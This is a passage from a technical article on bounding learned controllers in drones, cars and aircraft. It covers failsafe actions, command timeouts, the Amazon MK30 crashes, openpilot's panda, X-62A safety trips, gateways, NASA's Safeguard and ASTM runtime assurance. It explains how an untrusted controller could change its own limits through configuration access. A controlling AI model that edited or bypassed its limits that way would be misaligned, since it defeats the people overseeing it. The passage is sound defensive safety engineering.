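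Later Mars aircraft may use learned vision, and *MARTIAN* (2026) describes software that renders many training images for such systems from orbital maps of Mars. Ingenuity's algorithm counted the points it was following, and that count fell when the ground had too little visible detail. A network that outputs a position directly might not provide such a simple warning.

### The Amazon drones that switched off in flight

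A false reading does the most damage when software uses it to trigger an irreversible action. On 16 December 2024, an MK30 delivery drone was returning to its landing pad at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. At a height of 217 ft (66 m), it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 ft (56 m).

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a republished Bloomberg investigation, attributes both losses to lidar, the laser sensor that measured height. According to NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed, the software shut down the motors because false lidar readings indicated that the drones had landed, and a recent software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain.

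The part about rain is doubtful, because FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The NTSB's probable cause statement, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, attributes the loss of engine power to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and doesn't mention rain or lidar. All the accounts include a false height and a new version of the software, and none lists a learned policy as a cause.

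Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs under the drone that were pushed in when it touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's sources said the software required two of these three sensors to agree before it confirmed a landing. Under that rule, the lidar alone could not have confirmed a landing at 66 m, because both switches would have been open. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, and three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that a backup sensor of this kind might have prevented the crashes.

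Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called Bloomberg's reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that swapping one system for another would have prevented an accident. She said that Amazon had found other ways to do what the switches did, and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models. Nobody has shown what the MK27's sensors would have done with the MK30's software, and switches can jam or break. Still, Amazon's own remedy supports the argument for a second source. Kudrna said the company now used several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading could not cause an accident, but she declined to describe how this works. The FAA approved the changes, which included adjustments to the altitude sensing, on 12 March 2025.

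The second sensor doesn't need to be precise to prevent a motor shutdown in mid-air. A barometer drifts too much with the weather to measure the last few metres accurately, but the pressure would have to change by about 8 hectopascals during the flight for the barometer to show ground level at 66 m. The inspection drone's builder could therefore block motor shutdown while the barometer reads more than 15 m above the take-off point, and use a contact switch below that height.

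The second crash shows why a spare sensor of the same type adds less protection than it seems to. Two aircraft, each with its own lidar, failed within four minutes of each other. If one drone had carried two of these lidars, running the same new software in the same conditions, both could easily have falsely indicated that it had landed.

### Choosing sensors that fail differently

For the inspection drone, the most useful addition is still the forward rangefinder wired to the flight controller, because errors in the companion's position estimate don't affect it. Cameras and lasers both have trouble detecting glass, so both may fail at a window. Ultrasonic rangefinders detect glass, though usually only within a few metres, which is enough at very low speed.

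An optical flow sensor can also connect directly to the flight controller, giving it a velocity that the companion didn't produce. But the sensor needs texture on the ground, just as Ingenuity's camera did, and over a smooth, wet car park it could fail at the same time as the companion's own cameras. Separate wiring protects against a crash or a bug on the companion, but a builder also needs a sensor that works on a different principle, in case conditions make one type of sensor fail.

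GPS and vision make a better pair. Tall walls degrade GPS but surface texture doesn't affect it, while vision works best close to a detailed surface. ArduPilot can run the two side by side. With the right bit set in EK3_SRC_OPTIONS, each copy of the filter uses its own set of sources, so the first can use GPS and the second external navigation. Each copy needs its own inertial unit, and ArduPilot supports three sets of sources.

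Two other settings look similar but don't check the data. The first, which many builders use, switches from GPS outdoors to a camera indoors, as the VOXL page describes, so only one source is in use at a time. The second feeds every available velocity into the filter at once, which blends a bad source with a good one instead of detecting that they differ.

*EKF Source Selection and Switching* describes no automatic stop for when two copies of the filter disagree about the position. The builder would have to write one, preferably as a script on the flight controller so that it doesn't depend on the companion.

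Suppose GPS stays within 3 m of the truth and a healthy camera stays within 1 m. The two can then differ by up to 4 m in normal flight, so the script should stop the drone when they differ by more than that. Until it does,

camera error ≤ difference + GPS error ≤ 4 + 3 = 7 m

Drift that would otherwise grow by 12 m a minute now has a limit, which the builder can include in the fence margin. At 2.5 m/s, the margin rises from 5.6 m to 9.6 m. On a site 60 m wide, this leaves the drone a strip of about 41 m, compared with 49 m before. The limit is too loose to help the drone avoid a wall 3 m away, so it still needs the rangefinder for that.

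The check also depends on the assumed GPS error. If reflections from the façade push that error to 8 m, the script will repeatedly stop the drone even when the camera data is correct. Raising the threshold to 9 m prevents these false stops, but it also raises the ceiling to 17 m and shrinks the usable strip to about 21 m. The builder needs GPS logs from the actual façade before choosing the threshold.

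A second position source can introduce its own faults. In the forum thread *EKF3*, a user running external navigation and GPS together reported that the position jumped when GPS came back with poor reception after an outage, although the camera had been reliable throughout, and asked how to stop the filter from resetting to bad GPS data. A builder who adds GPS as a check on the camera should test GPS loss and return as carefully as camera failure.

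When two sources disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. A third source can help identify the faulty one if it fails for different reasons. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* suggests keeping a health score for each sensor and preferring the healthier one, while the others keep running so that the system can detect faults and recover. In its example, rain makes a camera occasionally fail the innovation test while radar keeps working normally. Without radar, the filter could fall back only on its inertial sensors.

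With only two position sources, the drone has to stop without knowing its position when they disagree, and it needs a velocity measurement to stop. Suppose GPS gives 2 m/s toward the wall and the camera gives zero. If the camera is wrong and the flight controller uses it, the drone keeps moving toward the wall. If GPS is wrong and the flight controller uses it, the drone ends up moving backward at 2 m/s. The flight controller can always level the drone using only its gyroscopes and accelerometers, but a level drone coasts and then drifts with the wind. At 1 m/s, it would cover the 3 m to the wall in three seconds. A forward rangefinder helps here too, because it measures the drone's speed toward the wall independently of GPS and the camera. If its reading falls from 3.0 to 2.8 m in a tenth of a second, the drone is approaching the wall at 2 m/s.

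## Choosing what happens when a limit is reached or the companion falls silent

When the flight controller detects a breach, a failed sensor or a silent companion, it has to respond while the vehicle is still moving. A ground robot can usually cut its power and roll to a stop, but a multicopter that cuts its power at a height of 30 m falls. A boat with its motor off drifts with the current. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so it waits by circling. At 15 m/s in a 45° bank, it needs clear air about 46 m wide to do this.

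A drone therefore has no action as safe as switching off a machine on the ground. For each trigger, the builder has to choose an action whose requirements are likely to be met when that trigger occurs.

### What each action needs to know

| Action | What it depends on | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and hover | Velocity, then position | Drifts if the estimate is wrong; drains the battery; may hold the drone above people |
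| Return to launch | Position, home, a clear route | Hits something between the drone and home |
| Land | Attitude, rate of descent, clear ground below | Comes down on a person, a balcony or a cable |
| Cut the motors | Nothing | The drone falls |
| Hand over to a person | A radio link and a pilot who is ready | The pilot reacts late or wrongly |

Braking is usually the best first action because it removes kinetic energy and leaves the other actions available. But it only postpones the decision, because a drone with four minutes of charge left has to come down within that time, wherever it is hovering.

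Returning needs the most information. Suppose the inspection drone takes off from a car park south of the building and is working on the north façade when its battery runs low. The straight line home runs through the building. ArduPilot's return mode first climbs to a set height, which the builder should place above the roof and below the altitude fence. The climb can still take the drone into a balcony or an overhanging roof. ArduPilot's SmartRTL mode instead retraces the recorded path, which avoids unexplored air but relies on the position estimate. If a camera-based estimate drifts by 0.2 m/s, the part of the path recorded a minute ago is 12 m out of place.

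A drone can land without a position estimate. The flight controller uses the gyroscopes and accelerometers to keep it level and the barometer to measure its rate of descent, but the wind carries it sideways. A drone that descends from 30 m at 1 m/s while drifting at 1 m/s lands 30 m downwind of where it started, and the flight controller cannot detect what is there.

Cutting the motors is a possible last resort because it needs no measurements, but the drone keeps moving forward as it falls. A fall from 30 m takes 2.5 s, and a drone that was flying at 10 m/s can cover 25 m in that time if air resistance is small. Braking from the same speed takes 23 m and leaves the drone intact. A fall from 5 m takes 1 s, so the drone would travel only about 10 m. Cutting the motors makes most sense after touchdown, or when an unresponsive drone is about to leave the cleared area and there are people beyond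 it.

Using the same setting for every trigger would therefore be wrong in some cases. If the drone crosses the site fence with a good position estimate, it can brake and return. If the position estimate has failed, returning is the worst choice on the list and landing is probably the best, provided the crew has kept the ground clear.

ArduPilot blocks mode changes outside the fence, and this block may also apply to the pilot's mode switch. If it does, a drone that brakes after a breach could hover outside the fence until its battery runs down. A builder who chooses braking should test in a simulator whether the pilot can still take over.

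### How far the drone flies after the companion falls silent

In Guided mode, the parameter GUID_TIMEOUT sets how long the flight controller keeps following the last command when no new one arrives (3 seconds by default). According to ArduPilot, the vehicle then slows to a stop if that command set velocity or acceleration, and holds a level hover if it set attitude.

Suppose the companion crashes just after telling the inspection drone to fly at 10 m/s. The drone flies 30 m before the timeout expires and needs another 23 m to stop, for a total of 53 m. For a timeout of T seconds, the distance is

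v·(T + τ) + v²/(2a)

which is the braking rule with the timeout added to the reaction delay.

| Last commanded speed | 3 s timeout | 1 s timeout | 0.5 s timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 3.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.0 m |
| 2.5 m/s | 9.5 m | 4.5 m | 3.3 m |
| 5 m/s | 21.5 m | 11.5 m | 9.0 m |
| 10 m/s | 53 m | 33 m | 28 m |

With the default setting, a drone 3 m from the façade hits it even if the last command was to fly toward it at only 1 m/s.

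The site fence needs no extra margin for the companion timeout, because the flight controller checks the fence whether or not the companion is sending anything. A drone that crosses the fence during the timeout starts its breach action at the fence. The timeout matters for obstacles inside the fence, which the flight controller may be unable to detect.

Lower-level commands make the wait more dangerous. If the last command was an acceleration of 2 m/s² and no speed cap applies, a drone that starts at 10 m/s reaches 16 m/s after 3 s. It has then flown 39 m and needs another 56 m to stop. If the last command was a 15° lean, a drone that starts from rest reaches about 8 m/s and flies 12 m in the same time. Levelling off then stops the acceleration but does not brake, so the drone may coast much farther. A timeout offers no protection if the last command was a rotation of 200° per second, because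 the drone would turn over more than one and a half times in 3 s.

### Choosing a shorter timeout

The timeout has to be longer than the ordinary gaps between messages, or the drone will keep braking unnecessarily. If the companion sends ten commands a second, they normally arrive 0.1 s apart. The Linux timing test described earlier found stalls of up to 0.4 s. A timeout of 0.5 s just covers one such stall plus one normal interval. A builder should record the real gaps over several flights, with the vision software and logging running at full load.

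The distance to the nearest obstacle sets the upper limit. Rearranging the formula for a free distance d gives

T ≤ d/v − v/(2a) − τ

If the drone works 3 m from the façade and should stop at least 1 m short of it, d is 2 m. At 1.5 m/s toward the façade, the timeout can be up to 0.7 s. At 2.5 m/s, the timeout would have to be zero, so the drone has to fly more slowly. With a timeout of 0.5 s, the highest safe speed toward the façade is about 1.7 m/s.

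These figures assume that the drone brakes at 2.5 m/s² after a timeout. A builder should measure the actual deceleration by stopping the companion's software in flight over open ground. When the two limits allow a range of timeouts, a shorter one is usually better, because a late timeout can lead to a collision, while a false one only makes the drone brake until the next command arrives.

A timeout detects only missing messages, and a faulty companion may keep sending messages. Builders often run the policy in one program and the MAVLink connection in another. If the connection program repeats the latest velocity command ten times a second, it will keep doing so after the policy crashes, and the flight controller will never detect a gap. The connection program should send each policy output once, and send nothing when the latest output is more than a fraction of a second old. Even then, a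 policy working from a frozen camera image will produce new commands on schedule, so the timeout won't trigger.

### Position targets do not expire

The timeout does not cover position commands. A user in the forum thread *SET_POSITION_TARGET_LOCAL_NED does not "time out" when sending velocity* first reported that velocity commands never expired, then corrected this after further tests. The drone stopped in mid-air when velocity commands stopped arriving, but it kept flying to a position target without further messages.

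For the inspection drone, this failure is often milder, because the drone stops when it reaches its last target. How much milder depends on the distance to that target. If the policy sends a point 40 m along the façade and the companion then crashes, the drone flies all 40 m with nothing checking the path ahead. If the policy only sends points up to 2 m ahead, the drone stops within 2 m. But such short distances limit its speed to about 3.2 m/s, because it must be able to stop at each target from 2 m away. With the smooth-path option on, it may also pause at every target.

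The drone loses even this protection when the companion gives targets relative to the vehicle. A target "ten metres ahead" is a new place each time the message arrives, so a program stuck repeating it sends the drone away indefinitely, as the same user pointed out. Repeating a target in a fixed frame does not move the target.

None of this necessarily applies to other vehicles. A feature request in ArduPilot's code repository, which covers planes, rovers and copters, says it is unclear which commands persist and which expire. The request is for developers to test both kinds, confirm that the fence stops a runaway vehicle in Guided mode, and make sure a failed companion cannot cause a flyaway.

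Once the drone has stopped or reached its target, it may hover until the low-battery failsafe triggers. A script on the flight controller could respond sooner, for example by starting a return after the companion has been silent for 20 seconds.

This plan fails if the companion also supplies the position estimate, because a crash stops the commands and the position data together. The drone can still stop from 2.5 m/s, since that takes less than 2 seconds and the inertial sensors are good enough for that long. Hovering is harder because, with the accelerometer bias of 0.05 m/s² used earlier, the drone could drift the 3 m to the façade in about 11 seconds. So a drone that flies on external navigation should land soon after the companion falls silent, or switch to a position source that the companion does not supply.

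### A contingency landing that ended in a crash

Amazon's MK30 uses onboard perception for contingency landings, which gives it more information than a flight controller has on its own. Amazon lost an MK30 while testing this function at Pendleton, Oregon, on 21 February 2025.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes the test, in which Amazon's staff placed a cart in the delivery area as an obstacle. While the MK30 hovered over the area, another employee flew a small commercial drone above it. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, as planned. It struck the cart on the way down and came to rest on the ground beside it. It then climbed again without a command, began to oscillate, and crashed. Nobody was hurt, but the upper wing struts and fuselage suffered substantial damage.

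The sky was clear, with visibility of 10 miles and a wind of 6 knots (3 m/s). Amazon reported no mechanical failure before the accident. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. Its findings also list the pilot's control of the aircraft and the effect of ground equipment.

The drone correctly descended in response to the hazard above it, but came down on the cart. Any automatic descent carries this risk, and an ArduPilot drone without a downward-looking sensor could not have detected the cart. One accident in a staged test is not enough to estimate how often contingency landings fail in service. The same function worked after the cable strike in Waco nine months later.

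The NTSB's report gives no cause for the second climb. If the motors had stopped as soon as the drone came to rest, the accident might have ended with the collision with the cart. But Amazon had lost two MK30s at the same site two months earlier when their motors shut down in the air, so a rule that cuts power on landing needs the contact switch and barometer check suggested earlier. A builder can also require that a person restart the motors after any emergency landing.

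### openpilot and the driver

Many designs leave the hardest cases to a person. The clearest account of the reasoning comes from openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software, which also provides some evidence of where that reasoning fails. The software runs on a small computer with a camera that owners fit to an ordinary car. A neural network on the computer predicts the path the car should take. A microcontroller called the panda sits between the computer and the car and controls which steering, acceleration and braking messages reach the car.

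The panda passes or blocks control messages to the car but, unlike a flight controller, doesn't stabilise anything. In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma.ai explains that the panda stores a variable called `controls_allowed` and blocks control messages while it is false. The variable becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it. Pressing the brake pedal must always make it false immediately.

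The panda also limits what those messages can request. According to *Safety*, a page in comma.ai's documentation, the aim is to keep the car from changing its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. The limits follow the international standards ISO 11270 and ISO 15622. Under these limits, the strongest permitted steering command takes 0.9 s to move the car 1 m sideways.

If the sideways acceleration is constant, moving 1 m in 0.9 s takes about 2.5 m/s². A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has 0.9 m of space on each side, so a faulty model steering as hard as the panda allows would reach the lane line in a little under 0.9 s. After 1.5 s the car would be 2.8 m off its path, well into the next lane. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an article about cars that share the driving with a person, puts human response times at a fraction of a second in the best case and tens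 of seconds when a situation takes thought. The steering limit therefore protects a driver who is watching the road with hands close to the wheel, but does much less for one who is looking at a phone.

That is why comma.ai's safety model also requires the driver to pay attention. A camera monitors the driver's face, and the software gives escalating warnings if the driver looks away. But this monitoring runs on the same computer as the driving model, outside the panda. The steering limits and the brake pedal don't depend on that computer, but the limits achieve little unless the driver is paying attention. So comma.ai's claim that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network or anything else running on that computer is not accurate for the driver's attention.

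The blog post also argues that in a system of this kind "doing nothing is always a safe option", because the driver is always driving and the car may stop helping at any time. This argument does not apply to drones, because a drone falls if its controller does nothing. Even on the road, when a stopped car is in the lane ahead, doing nothing is safe only if the driver brakes.

openpilot's documentation is open about this. *Limitations* warns that the cruise control may not work properly when a vehicle in the same lane is not moving, or when the situation calls for abrupt braking, because comma.ai deliberately limits how hard openpilot can brake. The limit that keeps a false alarm from slamming on the brakes also weakens a justified emergency stop. As an illustration, a car at 30 m/s (67 mph) needs 150 m to stop at 3 m/s² but only 56 m at 8 m/s².

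On 21 September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into five crashes of this type. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that in each one, a car with a comma.ai device hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane. Three people died and 11 others were injured. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes" and said the system may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices.

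In one of the fatal crashes, in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, killing two of the Toyota's back-seat passengers. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that other developers had modified. comma.ai's rules forbid such versions from weakening driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and braking, and require any version that changes the safety code to pass the full set of safety tests.

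Whether FrogPilot followed those rules may matter less than it seems, because the tests check that the panda blocks commands that are too strong, while the investigators are asking why the cars did too little. A panda working correctly would still allow a car to keep its speed and drive into a stopped vehicle. NHTSA has not reached a conclusion. The five crashes do not show whether openpilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, but they are consistent with the gap that comma.ai's own documents describe.

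Ford's partial automation had the same gap as openpilot, in that its design left the driver to spot hazards and failures of the automation. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in early 2024 in which Ford cars with partial automation hit stationary vehicles on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia.

### The X-62A and its safety pilots

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to fly under experimental controllers. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

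The school upgraded the aircraft's computers for the learned agents but did not change the trips. Bill Gray, its chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a trip can be disconcerting because "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. He said that every test with the agents counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

The practical gain was faster development. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. No certification process could review that many changes between flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the safety trips with letting one team update its agents from flight data and fly them again within hours.

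By September 2023 an agent was flying mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 ft (610 m) of each other at 1,200 mph (536 m/s). If that was their closing speed, they would have met in about 1.1 s on a collision course. A safety pilot would have had almost no time to recognise and correct a mistake, so safety depended on choosing paths that kept the aircraft apart. The team had also worked up to these passes gradually, beginning with defensive manoeuvres.

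Two people were aboard the X-62A during the dogfights, according to Defense One (2024), and they could disconnect the agent independently of the automatic system. Kohler reports that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging but limited evidence about the agents, because the automatic trips act before a pilot needs to, and Kohler does not report how often they did. The pilots' switch could have gone unused even if the trips had disconnected an agent many times.

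The trips covered what the aircraft could measure about its own flight. People and procedures handled other hazards. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned formation flight under a neural network, gives examples. The flights would take place only in good visibility and between a minimum and a maximum altitude, which ruled out hitting terrain. A safety pilot would monitor the wingman aircraft that the network was flying and be ready to take control at any time as "the last line of safety". The plan also left enough spare distance to recover if a test exceeded its boundaries.

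Disconnecting the agent ends the test, which is acceptable for research but inconvenient in regular operations. Newer X-62A tests, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), instead used software that mixed the pilot's commands with a safe manoeuvre as the aircraft neared a limit and otherwise left them unchanged. The software enforced limits on g-force, altitude and area in all 14 test scenarios, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break them. However, a human flew those tests, and a learned agent might find command sequences that no pilot tried.

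The Aviationist (2026) reported in February that the X-62A still flew with test pilots in the cockpit who could disengage the agent.

### Giving the inspection drone's pilot time to act

The inspection drone's pilot stands on the ground with a radio. If the policy turns the drone toward the façade, 3 m away, and the pilot takes 2 s to respond, the delay in the braking rule rises from 0.3 s to 2.3 s and the highest safe speed is about 1.2 m/s. At 2.5 m/s the drone would need 7 m to stop. Two seconds is also optimistic for someone judging the gap between a small drone and a wall from 30 m below, perhaps after an uneventful hour.

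Most pilots therefore can't be relied on to prevent this collision. The X-62A's sequence, in which the automatic system stabilises the vehicle before the person takes over, suits the drone better. A forward rangefinder or a short timeout stops the drone, and the pilot then decides whether to return, land or continue. The pilot can safely take 20 seconds to decide if the drone is holding its position, but has only 15 seconds if its position estimate is drifting toward the wall at 0.2 m/s.

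The controls should also make the handover safe. ArduPilot's Stabilize mode connects the throttle stick almost directly to the motors, so the drone drops if the pilot switches to it with the stick at the bottom. Loiter is the better choice while the position estimate is good. If the estimate has failed, AltHold still works, but the pilot has to counter the wind by hand. The mode switch should offer both, and the pilot should keep the throttle stick centred while the policy is flying, so that the drone does not descend when they take over.

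## Keeping the limits independent of the companion

The flight controller stores the speed limit, the fence and the command timeout as settings. In an ordinary ArduPilot installation, the companion can change them because the same cable carries both its movement commands and configuration. ArduPilot's *MAVLink Interface* lists parameters, flight modes, arming, the home position, stored missions and file transfer alongside Guided-mode movement.

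This access can cause trouble even without hostile software. Suppose the builder tested the inspection drone over an open field, using a start-up script on the companion that sets the speed limit to 10 m/s, and forgot to delete the script. The site fence has a margin of 5.6 m, calculated for 2.5 m/s. At 10 m/s the drone may need 28.5 m to stop, so it could end up 23 m outside the site even though the fence code works as intended.

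A limit binds only if the thing it limits cannot change it. Builders can arrange this in several ways:

| Design | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway on its own processor | Unlisted messages from the companion | Unwise commands of a listed type |
| Separate link for configuration | Setting changes on the companion's link, if the flight controller refuses them there | Unwise movement commands |
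| Message signing | Messages from anyone without the key | Any message from a sender with the key |
| Firmware without unneeded functions | Use of those functions by anyone | Misuse of the functions that remain |
| Separate termination device | Flight beyond a boundary, even if the flight controller fails | Collisions inside the boundary |

### Gateways and separate links

A gateway is a small microcontroller wired between the companion and the flight controller. It reads each message and forwards only the types on a list, much as comma.ai's panda does in a car. For the inspection drone, the list might contain little more than position targets. Besides type masks, the gateway has to check command numbers, because one MAVLink message type can carry many commands, and permitting that type would permit all of them. The gateway can also reject messages based on their values, such as a position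 target outside the site.

A filter running as another program on the companion would catch many of the policy's mistakes, but a program with administrator rights on the same computer could stop or alter it. A gateway on its own processor avoids this if it is the only route to the flight controller and the companion cannot load new software onto the gateway. If the gateway hangs, the flight controller receives nothing and the drone behaves as if the companion had crashed.

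External navigation weakens a gateway, which then has to pass the companion's position data as well as its commands, including any slow drift.

Alternatively, the builder can give configuration its own link, such as a radio to the ground station, and allow only movement commands on the companion's port. The flight controller has to reject settings sent to the companion's port, or the extra link only adds a second way to change them. Autopilots can also forward messages from one link to another, so the builder has to check the routing. The strictest arrangement allows configuration only through a USB cable that the crew unplugs before take-off, though nobody can then correct a bad setting in flight.

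New firmware can give the companion more access to the flight controller over the same link. The release notes for PX4 version 1.18 describe a feature that lets MAVLink programs read from and write to the flight controller's serial ports, including the GPS ports. Another feature lets them choose in flight which sensors the state estimate uses. A builder who reviewed the companion's access under version 1.17 therefore has to review it again.

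### What a signature proves

A MAVLink message can carry a signature, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and discards the message if the codes differ. This stops a stranger with a radio from commanding the drone, but it doesn't restrain a companion that has the key, because the companion's signature is valid even when the policy commands full speed toward the façade.

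Version 1.18 of PX4 adopted the standard form of signing, so any ground station that supports signing can protect its link. Signing takes effect only when a valid key is on the flight controller's memory card, and the vehicle rejects new keys while armed. Some receivers that report nearby aircraft cannot sign, so PX4 accepts unsigned traffic messages, but only on a link that the builder has set up for such a receiver.

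That exception depends on where a message arrives as well as who sent it, and messages from a companion need to be handled the same way. A drone with both a radio and a learned policy can use signing to protect the radio link from outsiders and a gateway to restrict what the companion may send over its cable.

### Fixing limits in the firmware

A builder can compile ArduPilot or PX4 without the functions a drone doesn't need, or write a limit into the code as a constant. The companion's messages then can't change that limit, because changing it requires new firmware. PX4's developers similarly removed nine settings in version 1.18 and made the previous default behaviour permanent. A builder who maintains a private version has to merge every later correction into it, including fixes to the state estimator that the limits rely on.

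An upgrade can also weaken a protection without any action by the companion. In PX4 1.17, setting the parachute option to 1 prevented arming if the parachute system was missing or unhealthy. In 1.18, the same value produces only a warning, and the upgrade does not change the stored value, so the builder has to raise it to at least 2 to restore the block. Comparing settings before and after the upgrade would not reveal the problem, so the crew has to test the behaviour by disconnecting the parachute and trying to arm.

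PX4 now publishes a software bill of materials with each build, listing the sources that went into it. This list helps a builder confirm what a firmware file contains, but it doesn't show whether the code is correct.

### Safeguard

All these measures leave the limits inside the flight controller, so a fault in its software can defeat both the control and the limits. *SAFEGUARD* (Young, Dill and colleagues) describes a NASA device that enforces a boundary from outside the autopilot. The paper argues that geofences in commercial drones usually share a processor and operating system with the autopilot, and that it is hard to establish confidence in such a fence when the autopilot was not developed to aviation standards. Most fences also depend entirely on satellite positioning.

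Safeguard therefore does its own positioning. The prototype used GPS together with Locata, a network of small ground transmitters that provides positions by radio without satellites. Before take-off, the operator loads the outlines of one region the drone must stay in and any number it must stay out of.

The device keeps three boundaries around each region. The hard boundary is the line the drone must never cross. The terminate boundary lies a distance ε inside it, where ε is the farthest the drone could travel after termination begins. The warning boundary lies a distance ρ·ε inside the hard boundary, where ρ is a factor greater than 1 that the operator chooses. Both distances change with the drone's speed.

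Suppose termination means cutting power to the inspection drone's motors at a height of 30 m. Without air resistance, the formula

ε = v·√(2h/g)

gives the 25 m found earlier for 10 m/s, and 6 m for 2.5 m/s. If ρ is 1.5, the warning comes 37 m from the edge at the higher speed, and a 60 m site has no place from which the drone could fly at an edge without triggering one. At 2.5 m/s the warning comes at about 9 m and leaves a strip 41 m wide. Position error and wind would narrow it. In a 5 m/s wind, the falling drone could drift roughly 12 m.

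Safeguard has two output lines. The warning line normally goes to the autopilot, which can then stop or turn back. The terminate line goes to a separate mechanism that might release a parachute or disconnect the motors, so it can work even if the autopilot does not respond to the warning.

The device does little enough that it can be checked thoroughly. It uses two different geometric methods to decide whether the drone is inside a region. The team specified and verified the boundary algorithms with a mathematical proof tool, which exposed awkward shapes that the code had to handle. They also developed the software to NASA's requirements for mission-critical uncrewed spacecraft.

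In one series of flights, Safeguard was not connected to the drone's controls, and the drone crossed the same boundary repeatedly. Safeguard gave no false alarms and missed no crossings. In another test, a drone flew at 8 m/s toward a forbidden zone above a road junction. The warning made it back away, and it did so again on two slower attempts. When the team then simulated an autopilot that ignored warnings, Safeguard triggered termination in time to keep the drone out of the zone.

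That last result is good evidence for the detection and timing, but weaker for the final step. The terminate signal commanded a landing instead of cutting the power, to spare the aircraft, so this flight did not test how far the drone would fall. Young and colleagues said they needed better estimates of that distance, especially in wind. They proposed planning for the worst forecast wind and cancelling flights when the wind exceeds a set speed.

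Weight is also a drawback for small drones. The team estimated that a rugged version would weigh 8 oz (227 g), or 11% of the inspection drone's weight.

The designer also has to decide what the motor cut-off does when the device loses power. If it opens, a loose connector can bring the drone down. If it needs power to open, the same fault leaves the drone unprotected, and nobody may notice. A small separate battery makes either failure less likely, and a check before take-off should confirm that the device is working.

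### Safeguard on an ArduPilot drone

NASA later installed Safeguard on an eight-motor drone running ArduPilot. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, reports 115 flights between August 2021 and October 2023. The researchers treated the autopilot as the unproven part and used separate research computers to monitor it, reversing the usual division of trust.

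Safeguard continuously calculated the path the drone would take to the ground if it lost all power, and commanded an immediate landing if that path crossed a boundary. Other software monitored the battery, motors, satellite reception and radio link, and compared the drone's position with a stored map of obstacles. The computers only logged the actions they would have taken during the first 61 flights, but could command ArduPilot to land, return or hover during the other 54.

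Ancel and colleagues describe two of those flights in detail, during which the software intervened automatically ten times. Each time, it followed a fixed ranking that put landing first, returning second and hovering last. At one point the drone was too close to a building, which called for a hover, and also approaching a crowd, which called for a return. The software commanded the return and disregarded the hover. The buildings and crowds existed only in the software. Near a real wall, choosing a return without considering the wall could cause a collision.

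The pilot could operate a relay by radio to cut the connection between the research computers and the autopilot. A relay like this is an inexpensive addition to the inspection drone, and a faulty companion computer cannot send commands to the autopilot while the circuit is open. The pilot should select Loiter at the same moment, or the drone may continue to its last position target.

ArduPilot carried out every intervention, so the system could not have handled an autopilot that had lost control of the aircraft. The researchers note that a complete design would include an independent, highly assured controller for that case.

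### What ASTM F3269 requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out a general form for such designs. It covers runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller and overrides it before it breaks a limit. The standard dates from 2017, and ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. Builders can use this voluntary practice to support a case to a regulator.

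The design has four trusted parts. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor detects when the vehicle is about to leave its safe state, a switch selects which controller's output to use, and a recovery function supplies the safe alternative. Only the monitor may control the switch, and the recovery function may use only data that the input manager has checked. An ArduPilot fence whose settings the companion can edit would not fit this design, because unchecked data from the untrusted side could change the monitor's threshold.

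Designers also have to measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, as the braking rule does with its delay τ. They must keep the vehicle where the trusted parts work, a region that ASTM calls coverage:

coverage = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

Each M is the set of conditions in which one monitor can detect trouble, and each R is the set in which one recovery function can keep the vehicle safe. Suppose reflections make GPS useless within 5 m of the façade. A monitor that relies on GPS does not cover that strip, so a drone 3 m from the wall is outside the coverage even if it can brake safely there. A monitor that uses a forward rangefinder can cover the strip, except perhaps in front of windows.

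ASTM also advises designers to prevent rapid switching back and forth and to set an acceptable rate of false alarms. False alarms matter most for a device that can cut the motors, since each one could destroy the drone.

### European containment rules

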